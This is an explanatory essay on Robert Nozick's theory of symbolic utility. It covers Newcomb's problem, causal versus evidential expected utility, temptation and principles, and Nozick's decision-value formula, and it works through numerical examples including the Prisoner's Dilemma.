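# Robert Nozick's symbolic utility and the modelling of agents' values

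## Expected utility, Newcomb's problem and the origin of Nozick's idea

Symbolic utility is the utility an action has because it stands for something the agent values or disvalues. The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1938–2002), who taught at Harvard, set out the idea in the early 1990s. Most readers know him for his political philosophy in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), but he began in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent chooses, and symbolic utility is part of that field. Decision theorists ordinarily value an act by its results. But a person who refuses a single cigarette may know that one cigarette does almost no harm and feel that refusing it matters a good deal. Nozick wanted decision theory to account for that feeling, alongside the kinds of value that decision theorists already recognised.

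### Utility and expected utility

A utility is a number that represents how strongly an agent prefers an outcome. The numbers come from the agent's choices among gambles. Suppose the organiser of a concert likes a dry evening in the garden best, the hall next, and a garden in the rain least. We can set the best outcome at 10 and the worst at 0. If she is indifferent between the hall for certain and a gamble with a 0.6 chance of the dry garden and a 0.4 chance of the wet one, the hall has a utility of 6. Her preferences need not be selfish or concern money.

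The expected utility of an act A is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes O₁ to Oₙ, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(A) = prob(O₁) × u(O₁) + … + prob(Oₙ) × u(Oₙ)

If the chance of rain is 30 per cent, the garden has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, against 6 for the hall, so the organiser should choose the garden. If the chance is 50 per cent, the garden's expected utility falls to 5, so the organiser should choose the hall.

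Her choice has no bearing on the weather, so the probability of rain is the same for both acts. In many other choices, the probability of an outcome differs between acts. A student who revises, for example, is more likely to pass than one who does not. The obvious solution is to weight each outcome by its probability given the act, and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a general theory on this idea in 1965. Newcomb's problem shows that "given the act" is ambiguous.

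### Newcomb's problem

A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices offers you two boxes. The first holds $1,000. The second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the second. Before you choose, the being predicts your choice. He puts the million in the second box if he expects you to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. You know all this, and he knows that you know it.

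| | The million is in the second box | The second box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the second box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One argument favours taking only the second box. The being has almost certainly foreseen your choice, so you will leave with $1,000 if you take both boxes and $1 million if you take only the second.

The rival argument starts from the fact that the being has already acted. The million is either in the box or not, and your choice cannot change that. In either column of the table, you get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Decision theorists call this dominance, meaning that one act gives a better result than another whatever the state of the world.

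Dominance misleads when the act affects the state of the world. Schmidtz and Wright, in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, illustrate this with payoffs from Nozick's first paper on Newcomb's problem. One act yields 10 in the richer state and 4 in the poorer, while the other yields 8 and 3, so the first act dominates. Suppose the first act makes the poorer state 90 per cent likely, and the second makes the richer state 90 per cent likely. The dominant act then has an expected payoff of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, and the other has 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5, so following dominance would be a bad choice.

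In Newcomb's problem, though, taking one box does not put the million there. It is only very good evidence that the million is there. So there are two ways to weight the outcomes. Nozick (1991), in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, called the first the evidentially expected utility of an act, or EEU. Its weights are ordinary conditional probabilities, that is, how likely each outcome is given that the agent does the act, whether or not the act causes it:

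EEU(A) = prob(O₁ | A) × u(O₁) + … + prob(Oₙ | A) × u(Oₙ)

The causally expected utility, or CEU, has the same form, but each weight is the probability that the act would bring the outcome about:

CEU(A) = prob(A brings about O₁) × u(O₁) + … + prob(A brings about Oₙ) × u(Oₙ)

Nozick stated this second formula only in words because causal decision theorists have several versions of it, and he did not choose among them.

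If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, as in Schmidtz and Wright's example, and utility equals dollars, the EEU of taking only the second box is 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000. The EEU of taking both is 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000. Taking only the second box has the higher EEU whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. CEU instead uses the probability *p* that the million is already in the box, which your choice cannot alter. The CEU of taking only the second box is therefore 1,000,000*p* and the CEU of taking both is 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, so taking both is better by 1,000 whatever the value of *p*.

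People do not agree about which calculation to trust. *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Martin Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, includes Nozick's comments on the first 148 letters from readers who had tried to resolve the paradox. Eighty-nine readers would take one box and 37 would take both. Most of the others thought the set-up impossible, and five recommended cheating.

Nozick then leaned towards taking both boxes because of a case about an inherited disease. A man knows that his father was either S, who died of a painful genetic disease, or T, who did not carry it. The gene for the disease also brings a tendency towards scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he picks baseball because choosing the academic life would be a sign that S was his father and that he will die young. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", because nobody's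 choice of career can alter who his father was. Yet the evidential formula supports choosing baseball if the man cares enough about escaping the disease. The example shows that EEU can give a bad answer, but it does not settle Newcomb's problem. Nozick warned in the same column against forcing a verdict on a hard case by pointing to an easy one that resembles it. By 1991 he was willing to give some weight to both kinds of expected utility.

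### From the 1969 paper to the 1993 book

According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the Californian physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and Nozick learned of it at a cocktail party through a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician David Kruskal. Nozick discussed it in his Princeton dissertation, which he wrote under the philosopher of science Carl Hempel, and then in a 1969 paper, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". A large technical literature followed, in which other philosophers developed causal and evidential decision theory as full rivals, while Nozick wrote about politics, knowledge and personal identity.

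Nozick's interest in symbols had a separate origin. In *The Examined Life* (1989), a book of informal essays, he judged his earlier political philosophy inadequate because, as he later put it, it ignored how much the joint and official expression of social ties matters to people. He drafted his Tanner Lectures in the summer of 1989 and delivered them at Princeton on 13 and 15 November 1991. The first lecture is about what principles are for, and the second returns to Newcomb's problem. They grew into the first two chapters of *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), which contains the final version of the theory.

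### Temptation and crossing curves

In the lectures, Nozick came to symbolic utility through principles, by which he meant rules that group actions together. A principle can help a judge test a verdict against other cases, and it can reassure other people about how someone will behave. Nozick was most interested in a personal use of principles, which is to help people resist temptation. He relied for the psychology of temptation on George Ainslie, who had asked why people act on impulse against interests they recognise.

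People discount the future, so a delayed reward has less utility for them now than it will have when it arrives. If they discounted at a constant rate per day, two rewards at different dates would keep the same ranking throughout the wait, because the present utilities of both would grow in the same proportion each day. Ainslie pointed out that the discount curves may be more sharply bowed than a constant rate would make them, for instance hyperbolic, and that two such curves can cross.

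Suppose a student can go out on the night of day 10, for a utility of 40, or stay in and do well in a test on day 15, for a utility of 100. A student who goes out will do badly in the test. Let the present utility of each reward be its full utility divided by one plus the number of days still to wait.

| Day | Present utility of going out | Present utility of doing well in the test |
|---|---|---|
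| 0 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| 7 | 10.0 | 11.1 |
| 8 | 13.3 | 12.5 |
| 9 | 20.0 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 40.0 | 16.7 |

The test looks better to the student for the first week. The curves cross late on day 7, and the night out, the smaller reward, then looks better until it is over. If she resists it, she again prefers the test, and the test's utility rises to 100 on day 15.

Amartya Sen asked Nozick why the student's view on day 9 should count for less than her view on day 3. The question is fair, since on day 9 she really does prefer to go out. Nozick answered that the tempted interval is an unrepresentative sample of her opinions. In the example it takes up a little over two of the fifteen days, and she will later regret having gone out, whereas she would not regret having stayed in. He offered this as a rule of thumb with exceptions, and conceded that the case would be less clear if the tempted interval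 were longer than the rest. His answer has the merit of relying on the student's own preferences rather than on someone else's view of what is good for her.

Ainslie listed several ways of getting through the interval. A person can make the smaller reward unobtainable beforehand, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast. She can bet a friend that she will resist, which adds a penalty for giving in, or keep her mind off the reward's attractions. She can also adopt a principle, such as never eating between meals.

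### How one act comes to stand for all

It is not obvious how a principle could help, since the snack tastes as good as before and eating one still does little harm. On Nozick's account, a principle ties the decision about this snack to the decision about every snack. "This act now stands for the whole class", he wrote, and so it carries the disutility of the whole class. He also considered the possibility that a principle merely makes the utilities of the acts under it rise and fall together, but saw that this would not help anyone resist a temptation.

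The student's case shows why that can be enough. Suppose the same choice recurs every ten days, and on day 9 she looks ahead to ten such choices. Tonight's outing has a utility of 20.0, against 14.3 for the test. But she values the later tests more than the later outings, because both are still far off. Over all ten choices, the present utilities add up to 30.2 for always going out and 35.4 for always staying in. If she treats tonight's choice as settling all ten, she stays in, even though she enjoys an evening out as much as before.

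Nozick raised the objection to his own view that a person who is being tempted might adopt the opposite principle, always to give in. The same calculations explain why she would not. Temptations are spread out over time, so at any moment she is close to only one or two of them and still judges the distant ones coolly.

The device has drawbacks. The principle still applies after a lapse, so the next lapse again carries the disutility of all of them, and the agent can escape this only by dropping the principle and facing the original problem. Nozick therefore thought that an easy principle might be a better choice than a finer one that the agent will probably break. He also advised drawing a sharp line, so that she cannot later fudge whether she has crossed it. He was wary of a principle never to violate any principle, because it would make the slightest slip a disaster.

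Eating one snack does not oblige anybody to eat the next, so we still need to explain how the first can "stand for" the rest. Nozick found two ordinary links between a lapse now and lapses later. The first is evidential, because someone who breaks her principle today has reason to expect more lapses than she did before. The second is causal, because the lapse removes a barrier and the discouragement that follows may weaken her efforts. Decision theorists can already handle the first link through evidential expected utility (EEU) and the second through causal expected utility (CEU).

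The two links may be too weak to keep the student at home, however. Tonight's outing is worth 5.7 more than tonight's test, and the nine later pairs together favour staying in by 10.9. If going out tonight raised the chance of each later lapse by 30 percentage points, only 0.3 × 10.9, or about 3.3, would count against it, and she would go out. The rise would have to exceed 52 points before the probabilities alone kept her at home. Yet a person with a firm principle seems to feel the full weight of the series even when she does not believe that one lapse will lead to all the others. Nozick said only that it is "as if" she had made the one act bring all the rest with it, and he left it to others to investigate how people do this. He asked whether the symbolic tie is only the two changes in probability or "a further fact, not exhausted by these two strands", with its own effect on the act's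 utility. He believed that it was a further fact, and that an adequate decision theory would have to treat it explicitly.

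## What it means for an action to have symbolic utility

Nozick took from Freud his model of how an act gains value from what it stands for. Freudians explain a neurotic symptom that plainly harms the patient by finding a hidden meaning in it. Nozick pointed out that the meaning alone doesn't explain the symptom, since a symptom could stand for something the patient does not care about. The patient must also want or fear what the symptom stands for, and that want or fear must transfer to the symptom. Nozick knew of no clear statement of this transfer in Freudian writing, though he believed that some Freudian explanations presuppose it.

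### The definition

An act has symbolic utility for an agent when it symbolises a situation, the situation has utility for her, and some of that utility passes back to the act. Nozick called this transfer "imputation". If she dreads the situation, the act's symbolic utility is negative.

Decision theorists already impute utility to actions through their causal connections to outcomes. The concert organiser in the earlier example cares about a dry evening outdoors, not about putting chairs on a lawn, and the garden gets its expected utility of 7 from the evenings that might follow. Nozick proposed that an action can also get utility from a situation it symbolises. He insisted that symbolic utility does not differ from standard utility as metaphorical meaning differs from literal meaning. The symbolised situation has utility of the ordinary kind, which is imputed to the action through a symbolic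 connection instead of a causal one.

Suppose a woman lights a candle in her window on each anniversary of her brother's drowning. The candle stands for his being safe at home, which she wants more than almost anything. On Nozick's account, some of the utility of his being home carries over to lighting the candle, even though lighting it will not bring him back, she does not take it as a sign that he is coming, and she has no special liking for candles.

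Small changes to the story would give the act a different kind of value. If her brother were alive and needed a light to steer by, the act's value would be causal. If only a devoted sister would light it, and she did so to prove to herself that she was one, its value would be evidential. If she simply enjoyed the flame, she would value the act for its own sake. An act often has more than one of these kinds of value. Nozick noted that an act can symbolise being a certain sort of person, give some evidence that the agent is that sort, and have the causal effect of making it easier for her to go on thinking so.

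Symbolic utility also differs from the value of telling somebody something. Barron (2001), in *Rationality, Evolution, and Symbolic Utility*, illustrates this with a scene from the film *Quest for Fire*. A Stone Age hunter looks back at a valley where his band has had bad luck and kicks turf towards it, as a dog covers its droppings. The gesture has a point even though his enemies cannot see it and his companions, who already feel as he does, learn nothing from it. Other symbolic acts do need an audience. A marriage vow, for example, has its symbolic value only if the right people hear it.

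### Nozick's examples

Nozick's simplest case is the compulsive hand-washer. Washing stands for being rid of guilt, which the washer badly wants, so he is more attached to washing than a wish for clean hands would explain. His motive is private and probably unconscious. Men who risked death in duels to "maintain honour", by contrast, were aware of their motive, and everyone around them understood what accepting a challenge stood for. The example is not purely symbolic, because refusing could also have ordinary consequences, such as losing friends and prospects. But duellists seem to have cared about honour beyond anything it would bring them.

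Suppose a mining company can spend a sum either on digging out one trapped miner or on ventilation that would prevent five deaths over the next ten years. If only the number of lives matters, it should buy the ventilation, but many people would start digging. Nozick, citing the legal scholar Charles Fried, reported the argument that the symbolic meaning of making or refusing the effort affects this decision. He mentioned a similar argument about dying patients, that the meaning of feeding someone makes it worse to starve a patient than to switch off a respirator. Neither case proves that symbolic meaning influences the choice. Someone might dig out of duty, because she thinks we owe more to a person in danger now than to people whom nobody can yet name.

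Nozick's most ambitious example is ethical conduct in general. Kant held that a person who acts morally acts as a member of a "kingdom of ends", an ideal community of free and rational beings who make the laws they live by. A member of that community would tell an awkward truth, so on Nozick's view telling one symbolises membership, even though it does not cause anyone to become a permanent member. If the agent values membership, some of its utility passes back to telling the truth and becomes part of her reason for doing it. Others might see the same act as a way of being caring, or of recognising another person as a creature of God. Nozick conceded that Kant would have disliked this account, because the reason has force only for someone who happens to value what the act stands for.

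The two policy examples are more contentious. Nozick suggested that people support certain anti-drug measures because they symbolise reducing drug use, and minimum wage laws because they symbolise helping the poor, regardless of the policies' effects. He first put this cautiously, as something "one might claim", but a few pages later he listed drug prohibition beside compulsive handwashing as an act whose meaning leads people to accept extremely bad consequences. He gave no evidence about the effects of either policy, so the examples are best read as conjectures about why people support them.

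### Persistence as a mark of a symbolic motive

Nozick based the conjecture on the idea that symbolic motives show in how people respond to evidence. Suppose an agent does not value an act for its own sake, and strong evidence appears that it lacks its supposed effect. If she keeps doing it anyway, the symbolic connection probably explains much of her motivation. Sometimes she will even refuse to look at the evidence.

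Persistence has other possible causes, though. A supporter of the minimum wage may have read the evidence and found it weak, or he may want something else from the law. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2014), a post on an economics blog, points out that people who back a public policy usually have different and often inconsistent goals for it, and gives the minimum wage as an example. Disproving one benefit therefore does not disprove the others. Officials may keep a failed programme going because their jobs depend on it, and people often persist out of habit or because they hate to admit a mistake. Barron allows that some persistent acts may simply be irrational.

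A better test follows from Nozick's advice to reformers. He thought people would resist if a harmful symbolic policy were abolished without a replacement, because they would lose its symbolic utility, so a reformer should offer another policy that symbolises the same goal equally well. If supporters of a drug law willingly exchanged it for a harmless measure with the same meaning, habit and self-interest would be poor explanations of their earlier support. A refusal would be harder to interpret, since the substitute might just be a weak symbol.

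### Does utility pass back, or expression?

In the account so far, the utility of what an act symbolizes passes back to the act itself. Nozick also considered a rival account. Symbolic acts are often expressive, so perhaps the symbolic connection only allows the act to express an attitude, such as a longing for innocence. The agent then acts because expressing that attitude has high utility for him.

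He compared the two accounts by considering why the handwasher ever stops washing. Handwashing presumably always symbolises freedom from guilt, which presumably always has high utility. If being free of guilt has a utility of 8 for the washer, all of it passes to washing, and lunch has a utility of 5, then the washer should never stop to have lunch.

On the expressive account, he can always express his longing, but doing so is worth less to him when he has just done it. On the imputation account, the utilities change. After a wash he has less guilt to deal with, so the utility of being free of it may fall to 3, or it may stay at 8 while hunger raises the utility of lunch to 9. Barron thinks the expressive account is an unnecessary complication. The nutritional value of food is constant, yet nobody eats all day, because appetite varies, and an appetite for symbols could vary in the same way.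 This is a sound reply to anyone who thinks the puzzle refutes imputation, but Nozick had already defended imputation in much the same way.

The first version of that answer is awkward because, if washing really leaves the man with less guilt, part of its utility is causal after all. The second version, in which lunch becomes more attractive, avoids this difficulty.

Nozick did not choose between the accounts and thought the difference might be small, but it matters for his claim to have found a new connection. The duellist actually expresses his courage when he fights, so a decision theorist could list that expression among the ordinary results of fighting. The woman's brother never comes home, so his return cannot be listed as a result of her act. On the imputation account alone, an act takes its utility from a situation that it neither produces nor indicates.

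### How an act comes to symbolise something

A principle makes one act stand for others of the same type. An act can also stand for being a certain sort of person or for a state of the world. Nozick borrowed some categories from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's *Languages of Art* (1968) to describe how acts symbolize these things.

On Goodman's definitions, a symbol denotes a thing when it refers to that thing, as a name refers to its bearer. It exemplifies a property when it refers to the property and also has it. A tailor's swatch of red wool exemplifies redness because it is red and the tailor uses it to show the colour. A symbol expresses a property when it functions as an aesthetic symbol and refers to a property it has only metaphorically. Sad music, for example, expresses sadness but has it only metaphorically, since sounds do not feel sorrow.

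These relations can form chains. If a flag denotes a country and the country exemplifies freedom, the flag alludes to freedom, in Goodman's terms. Nozick cited a chain of five links that Catherine Elgin had described, but he noted that a chain can be very short. One word may be enough to link an act to a situation, if it applies literally to the act and metaphorically to the situation. For example, a person who washes his hands literally cleanses them, and people also speak of cleansing a conscience. Nozick added that an act sometimes symbolises a thing because it is the closest we can get to that thing.

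Goodman's categories describe the route from act to situation without settling how much utility travels along it. Nozick asked whether shorter chains transmit more, whether each link loses some, whether different kinds of link transmit different proportions, and why some symbolic connections seem to transmit none. He assumed only that an act's symbolic utility cannot exceed the utility of the situation it stands for, and can be less. For a situation M that the agent values, this amounts to

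SU(A) = *k* × u(M), where *k* lies between 0 and 1

Nozick had no theory of *k*, although its value can determine what an agent chooses. Suppose a man's honour has a utility of 100, three links connect it with accepting a challenge to a duel, and the danger counts for 40 against accepting. If each link transmits 80 per cent of the utility, the symbolic utility of accepting is about 51 and he fights. If each transmits half, it is 12.5 and he declines. Elsewhere Nozick wrote of people who equate the utility of an act with the utility of what it means, which would make *k* equal to 1. Questions about *k* arise even when the agent is certain of every outcome, and uncertainty about outcomes raises others.

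Barron quotes Paul Moser's complaint that talk of symbolic utility stays obscure until someone explains how symbols are created and exactly how a symbol relates to what it symbolises. Moser also wondered whether any two objects could be linked in this way. Uribe Botero, in *Racionalidad y autodeterminación*, asks how an agent could know that her act has symbolic utility. She takes symbolic utility to be an act's capacity to express what one is as a person, and Nozick did not explain how we know what we are. Drawing on the German philosopher Ernst Tugendhat, she answers that we settle what we are partly by acting, rather than finding it out first and then acting on it, so we must keep asking what sort of person we want to be. This is plausible for acts that express character, but Nozick's idea also covers other acts. The woman can know that the candle stands for a brother's return without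 knowing much about herself.

### Is it rational to count symbols?

Many people will think it is a mistake to value a symbol as if it were the real thing. The washer cleans his hands but remains as guilty as before, and the duellist dies. On this view, a rational person cares about what will actually happen and ignores what an action symbolizes.

Nozick answered first by asking what we would want if symbols did not matter to us. We would probably want comfort, security and wealth, but he suspected that people want even these partly for what they symbolize, such as a mother's care or release from the dependence of childhood. He also appealed to evolution. All human societies use symbols, so natural selection presumably gave us the capacity, which would make the satisfactions of symbolism as well founded as other innate ones. He guessed that symbols might have sustained desires while their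 objects were out of reach. Barron proposes instead that symbolic acts let early humans show their commitment to a group's norms, which made others more willing to cooperate with them. Either account could explain why we care about symbols, but neither shows that we should, just as the evolution of a sweet tooth does not show that we should eat more sugar.

In *The Nature of Rationality*, in a passage that Barron quotes, Nozick gave a sharper reply to critics who think that reason only finds means to our ends. He argued that they have no standard for calling any basic desire irrational, so they cannot single out a concern with symbols. This reply defends the woman with the candle, who knows that her brother is dead and wants to do something that stands for his return, but not a man who washes to get rid of his guilt. He has chosen a useless means, which is irrational even on the narrowest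 theory of rationality. In a footnote, Nozick himself asked whether to distinguish acting symbolically to achieve a goal from having a symbolic connection as the goal. Much of his defence depends on that distinction.

Nozick also thought that a symbol can sometimes be better than the real thing. A person who wants revenge but knows that it is wrong may do better to take it symbolically than to injure anyone. But he accepted that symbols are dangerous and recommended some precautions, because they can raise the stakes of a conflict until it turns violent and can lead people to do things with terrible results.

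One precaution is to keep track of which connections are symbolic and not mistake them for causal ones. Many Freudian meanings lose their power once the agent understands them. A related precaution is to ask whether a meaning would survive knowledge of its causes. A compulsive hand-washer who learned where his compulsion came from might no longer want to act on it, whereas the meaning of a romantic gesture usually survives such knowledge. Nozick thought that if a symbol does serious harm, a rational person would look for a less destructive one that is almost as satisfying, but he did not conclude that consequences must always outweigh symbolic meaning.

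These precautions work well for the hand-washer but badly for the duellist. A gentleman of 1800 could know that a duel was a symbol, know the history of the code of honour, and still fight. Nozick noticed something similar about wealth. Realising what they were doing might once have helped people who devoted their lives to status symbols, but some Americans now pursue status openly. Looking for a substitute is more promising, because the agent has to compare the harm that each symbol does. But a duel stands for courage because it may kill, and a harmless replacement might not stand for courage. The precautions also do nothing about a symbol whose meaning is vicious. A mob that burns a family's house to symbolise the purity of the nation may fully understand what it is doing.

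Nozick wanted a general criterion for separating good symbolic meanings from bad ones, but admitted he had none and could only advise vigilance in situations such as conflict. He pointed out that the usual theory of choice has the same limitation, since it takes an agent's preferences as given, however nasty they are. That is a fair defence of including symbols in a theory of rationality, but the theory still requires the duellist and the mob to weigh their symbols and gives them no grounds for judging those symbols bad.

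### The effect on Nozick's politics

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick's "real or apparent repudiation" of the minimal state he had defended in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* was based on symbolic utility. In a passage quoted by Cafe Hayek, he still wanted society to let conscientious objectors opt out of policies that the majority adopt as a "joint symbolic affirmation". In 2001 he said that rumours of his departure from libertarianism were much exaggerated. In *My Dinner with Nozick*, Schmidtz (2024) recalls Nozick explaining in 1999 that a state which lets people sell themselves into slavery may respect their freedom, but cannot stand for freedom unless it refuses to enforce the contract.

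## Decision-value: the formula and two worked examples

An act can matter to an agent because of what it causes, what it indicates and what it stands for. Nozick gave each of these a term in a single rule of choice. The decision-value of an act A is

DV(A) = Wc × CEU(A) + We × EEU(A) + Ws × SU(A)

and the agent should choose an act with the highest decision-value. Wc, We and Ws are the weights she gives to causally expected, evidentially expected and symbolic utility. If only Wc is above zero, she follows causal decision theory, and if only We is, she follows evidential decision theory. Nozick admitted that many other formulas would give each consideration a role, and chose this one because it is simple.

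### What the weights measure

Nozick came to the formula by asking what people would do in Newcomb's problem if the sum in the first box changed. If the dominance argument is correct, you should take both boxes even when the first holds a single cent. If the evidential argument is correct and the predictor is very reliable, you should take only the second box even when the first holds $900,000. Few people are comfortable with either conclusion, and Nozick inferred that nobody fully trusts the argument they rely on in the original problem. The weights could therefore measure confidence. Someone who is 70 per cent sure of causal decision theory and 30 per cent sure of its rival would hedge between them by setting Wc at 0.7 and We at 0.3.

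Nozick preferred a stronger reading, on which both principles are legitimate and the weights measure the force of each. If the weights measured confidence instead, a proof that causal decision theory is correct would reduce We to zero. Nozick's reading rules out such a proof, because evidence gives an agent a reason to act even when she knows all the causes. Symbolic utility fits his reading better, since nobody thinks that an agent should consider only symbols, and Ws can therefore hardly measure anyone's confidence in that view.

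People's discomfort with extreme cases supports the confidence reading just as well, so Nozick needed another argument. He imagined pills that make people follow one principle consistently. If an agent will face many Newcomb problems with large prizes, the evidential pill will have better results, so even causal decision theory recommends taking it. Evidential decision theory recommends the causal pill if she will face many cases like that of the inherited disease, because followers of the evidential principle would keep giving up benefits for nothing. Nozick concluded that there may be no single principle that is best in every possible world, and that adjustable weights let an agent fit her rule to the world she lives in.

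According to Barron, the philosopher David Christensen objected that a good reason to adopt a rule does not make the decisions under it rational. If Thought Police tortured everyone who corrected for their own biases, it would be sensible to stop correcting for them, but the biased decisions would still be irrational. Barron answers that the police cannot make biased beliefs true, whereas the predictor does put a million dollars in the box for people who will take only that box. But defenders of two-boxing already accept that one-boxers get richer, so his answer will not persuade them.

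### Newcomb's problem with a changing prize

Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, utility equals dollars, and the first box holds X dollars. Let *p* be the probability that the million is already in the second box.

| | Take only the second box | Take both boxes | Advantage of taking one |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEU | 990,000 | X + 10,000 | 980,000 − X |
| CEU | 1,000,000*p* | 1,000,000*p* + X | −X |

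Nozick calculated that a pure evidentialist would take one box whenever X is below $980,000. He did not put numbers on the weights, so the rest of this calculation is an illustration of his rule. If there is no symbolic term and Wc + We = 1, the advantage of taking one box is

We × (980,000 − X) − Wc × X = 980,000 × We − X

so the agent takes only the second box when X is less than 980,000 × We.

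| We | Sum at which she switches | Choice at $1 | Choice at $1,000 | Choice at $900,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | $931,000 | one box | one box | one box |
| 0.5 | $490,000 | one box | one box | both |
| 0.1 | $98,000 | one box | one box | both |
| 0.0005 | $490 | one box | both | both |
| 0 | none | both | both | both |

The middle rows show the switch that Nozick predicted. He did not mention that, to take both boxes at the usual $1,000, an agent must set We below 1,000/980,000, or about 0.001. Even someone who gives causal reasoning 99 per cent of the weight takes one box. People who take both boxes must therefore either give evidential reasoning almost no weight or value something about the act besides the money.

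There is some evidence that people's choices do depend on the stakes. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which people were more likely to take one box when the stakes were higher under evidential decision theory than under causal decision theory. But this need not mean that they weigh two principles. Schmidtz and Wright argue that someone who cannot rule out that her choice influences the prediction has an ordinary causal reason to take one box. If she gives that influence a probability of *r*, she should take one box when X is less than 980,000 × *r*, which is the same formula with *r* in place of We. Newcomb's problem excludes any such influence, but people who are told that the predictor is almost infallible may not fully believe that their choice has no effect on the prediction.

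Symbolic utility offers another explanation of two-boxing. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who defended causal decision theory, admitted that people like them would do worse, but replied that a predictor who rewards irrationality will naturally make irrational people rich. Nozick took this to show how much such people value being rational, and wondered whether the value was symbolic. Christensen said that he would take both boxes even if the first were empty, because "I would gain the satisfaction of not bowing to irrational impulse". That satisfaction is an ordinary effect of the act, but if taking both boxes also stands for being rational, the act has symbolic utility too.

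Suppose an agent has We = 0.1 and the first box holds $1,000. Before symbolic utility is counted, one-boxing has the higher value by 98,000 − 1,000 = 97,000, so she takes both boxes only if the weighted symbolic utility of doing so exceeds 97,000. If it is 97,510, she switches at $490, exactly like the agent in the table who sets We at 0.0005 and gives symbolic utility no weight. Nozick remarked that it would be hard to tell two such people apart. Changing the amount in the first box would never distinguish them, but doubling the prize in the second box would. With $2 million there and $1,000 in the first box, the agent who values the symbol takes one box and the other still takes both, provided that the larger prize does not alter what the act symbolizes.

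### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a sheriff makes the same offer to two prisoners who cannot make a binding agreement. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets twelve years. If both confess, they get ten years each, and if neither does, they get two years each. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does. Yet if both follow this reasoning, they each serve ten years instead of two. Game theorists call staying silent "cooperating" and confessing "defecting".

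A prisoner who thinks the other is very like him may regard his own silence as evidence that the other will stay silent. Evidential decision theory can therefore favour cooperating, while causal decision theory always favours defecting. Nozick expected people's choices to depend on the size of the payoffs as well as their order, and compared two games to show why. The tables list utilities, with yours first. The last entry of the high-risk game follows Barron's adaptation from Nozick's book.

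| High-reward game | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 1000, 1000 | 0, 1001 |
| You defect | 1001, 0 | 1, 1 |

| High-risk game | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | −200, 500 |
| You defect | 500, −200 | 2, 2 |

Nozick thought it rational to cooperate in the high-reward game and to defect against a stranger in the high-risk game. He did not calculate the decision-values, but we can do so for illustration, again with Wc + We = 1.

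In the high-reward game, defecting gains you 1 whatever the other player does, so its CEU is higher by 1. If you are certain that the other player will match your choice, cooperating has an EEU of 1000 and defecting has an EEU of 1. Cooperating's evidential advantage of 999 outweighs its causal disadvantage of 1 as long as We is above 0.001. If you are only 90 per cent sure of a match, We still only has to be above 0.00125.

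In the high-risk game, if a match is certain, cooperating has an EEU of 3, only 1 more than defecting. Defecting gets you 497 more than cooperating if the other player cooperates, and 202 more if the other player defects. If you thought these equally likely before choosing, the CEU of defecting is higher by 349.5, and you should cooperate only if the weight We is above about 0.997. If the chance of a match falls below about 99.86 per cent, even EEU favours defecting.

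Expecting a match does not by itself commit both players to cooperating. One could object that if the two of you are sure to act alike, the only possible results are 3 each and 2 each, so you should choose 3. Nozick replied that you may act alike because you both consider all four entries in the table and both conclude that you should defect. You cannot then delete two of the entries and start again.

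Symbolic utility can change the result. Cooperating may stand for being a cooperative person, because of its place in the whole table of choices and payoffs. If all three terms have equal weight in the high-risk game, cooperating wins only if its symbolic utility exceeds that of defecting by more than 349.5 − 1 = 348.5, about half the distance between the worst payoff and the best. This threshold rises from 201 to 496 as the agent's estimate of the chance that the other will cooperate rises from 0 to 1. In the high-reward game, a symbolic advantage of just over 1 would be enough for an agent who ignores evidence and weighs causes and symbols equally. So a person may sincerely value cooperativeness and still defect when the risk is high. Defecting can also have symbolic value, since Nozick noted that for some people it stands for "being rational, not being swayed by sentimentality".

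Nozick also suggested that when two people play repeatedly, cooperating symbolises being cooperative less and less as the other person keeps defecting, and defecting loses its negative symbolic utility. He proposed that the decline might be proportional to the other person's defections divided by her acts of cooperation, but this ratio is undefined if she has never cooperated. For a simpler illustration, suppose the symbolic advantage of cooperating in the high-risk game is 600 times the share of past rounds in which she cooperated, and you expect her to go on cooperating at the same rate. If you weigh causal and symbolic utility equally, and ignore evidential utility and future rounds, you will cooperate as long as she has done so in more than about 66 per cent of past rounds.

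Future rounds can give purely self-interested players a reason to cooperate too. The economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson had shown that a small chance that the other player will cooperate can make it rational to begin by cooperating, to encourage her. Their result seemed to depend on some doubt about whether the players were fully rational. Nozick argued that if maximising decision-value is rational, there can be a small chance that fully rational players will cooperate, even without a symbolic term. He did not work out what weights would lead them to cooperate throughout.

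### Does evidence deserve any weight?

The rule gives evidence some weight even when the agent knows that her act has no influence on what it indicates. In the case of the inherited disease, suppose the man prefers the academic life by 10, the disease has a disutility of 1,000, and his chance of having the gene is 80 per cent if he becomes an academic and 20 per cent if he plays baseball. The difference in probability counts for 600 against the academic life. With Wc + We = 1, he should choose baseball whenever We is above 10/600, or about 0.017. Nozick now accepted that such evidence has some weight, and noted that similar reasoning had influenced history. Calvinists believed that God had already decided whom to save, yet the signs of being chosen mattered to them, and scholars have linked this concern to the rise of capitalism.

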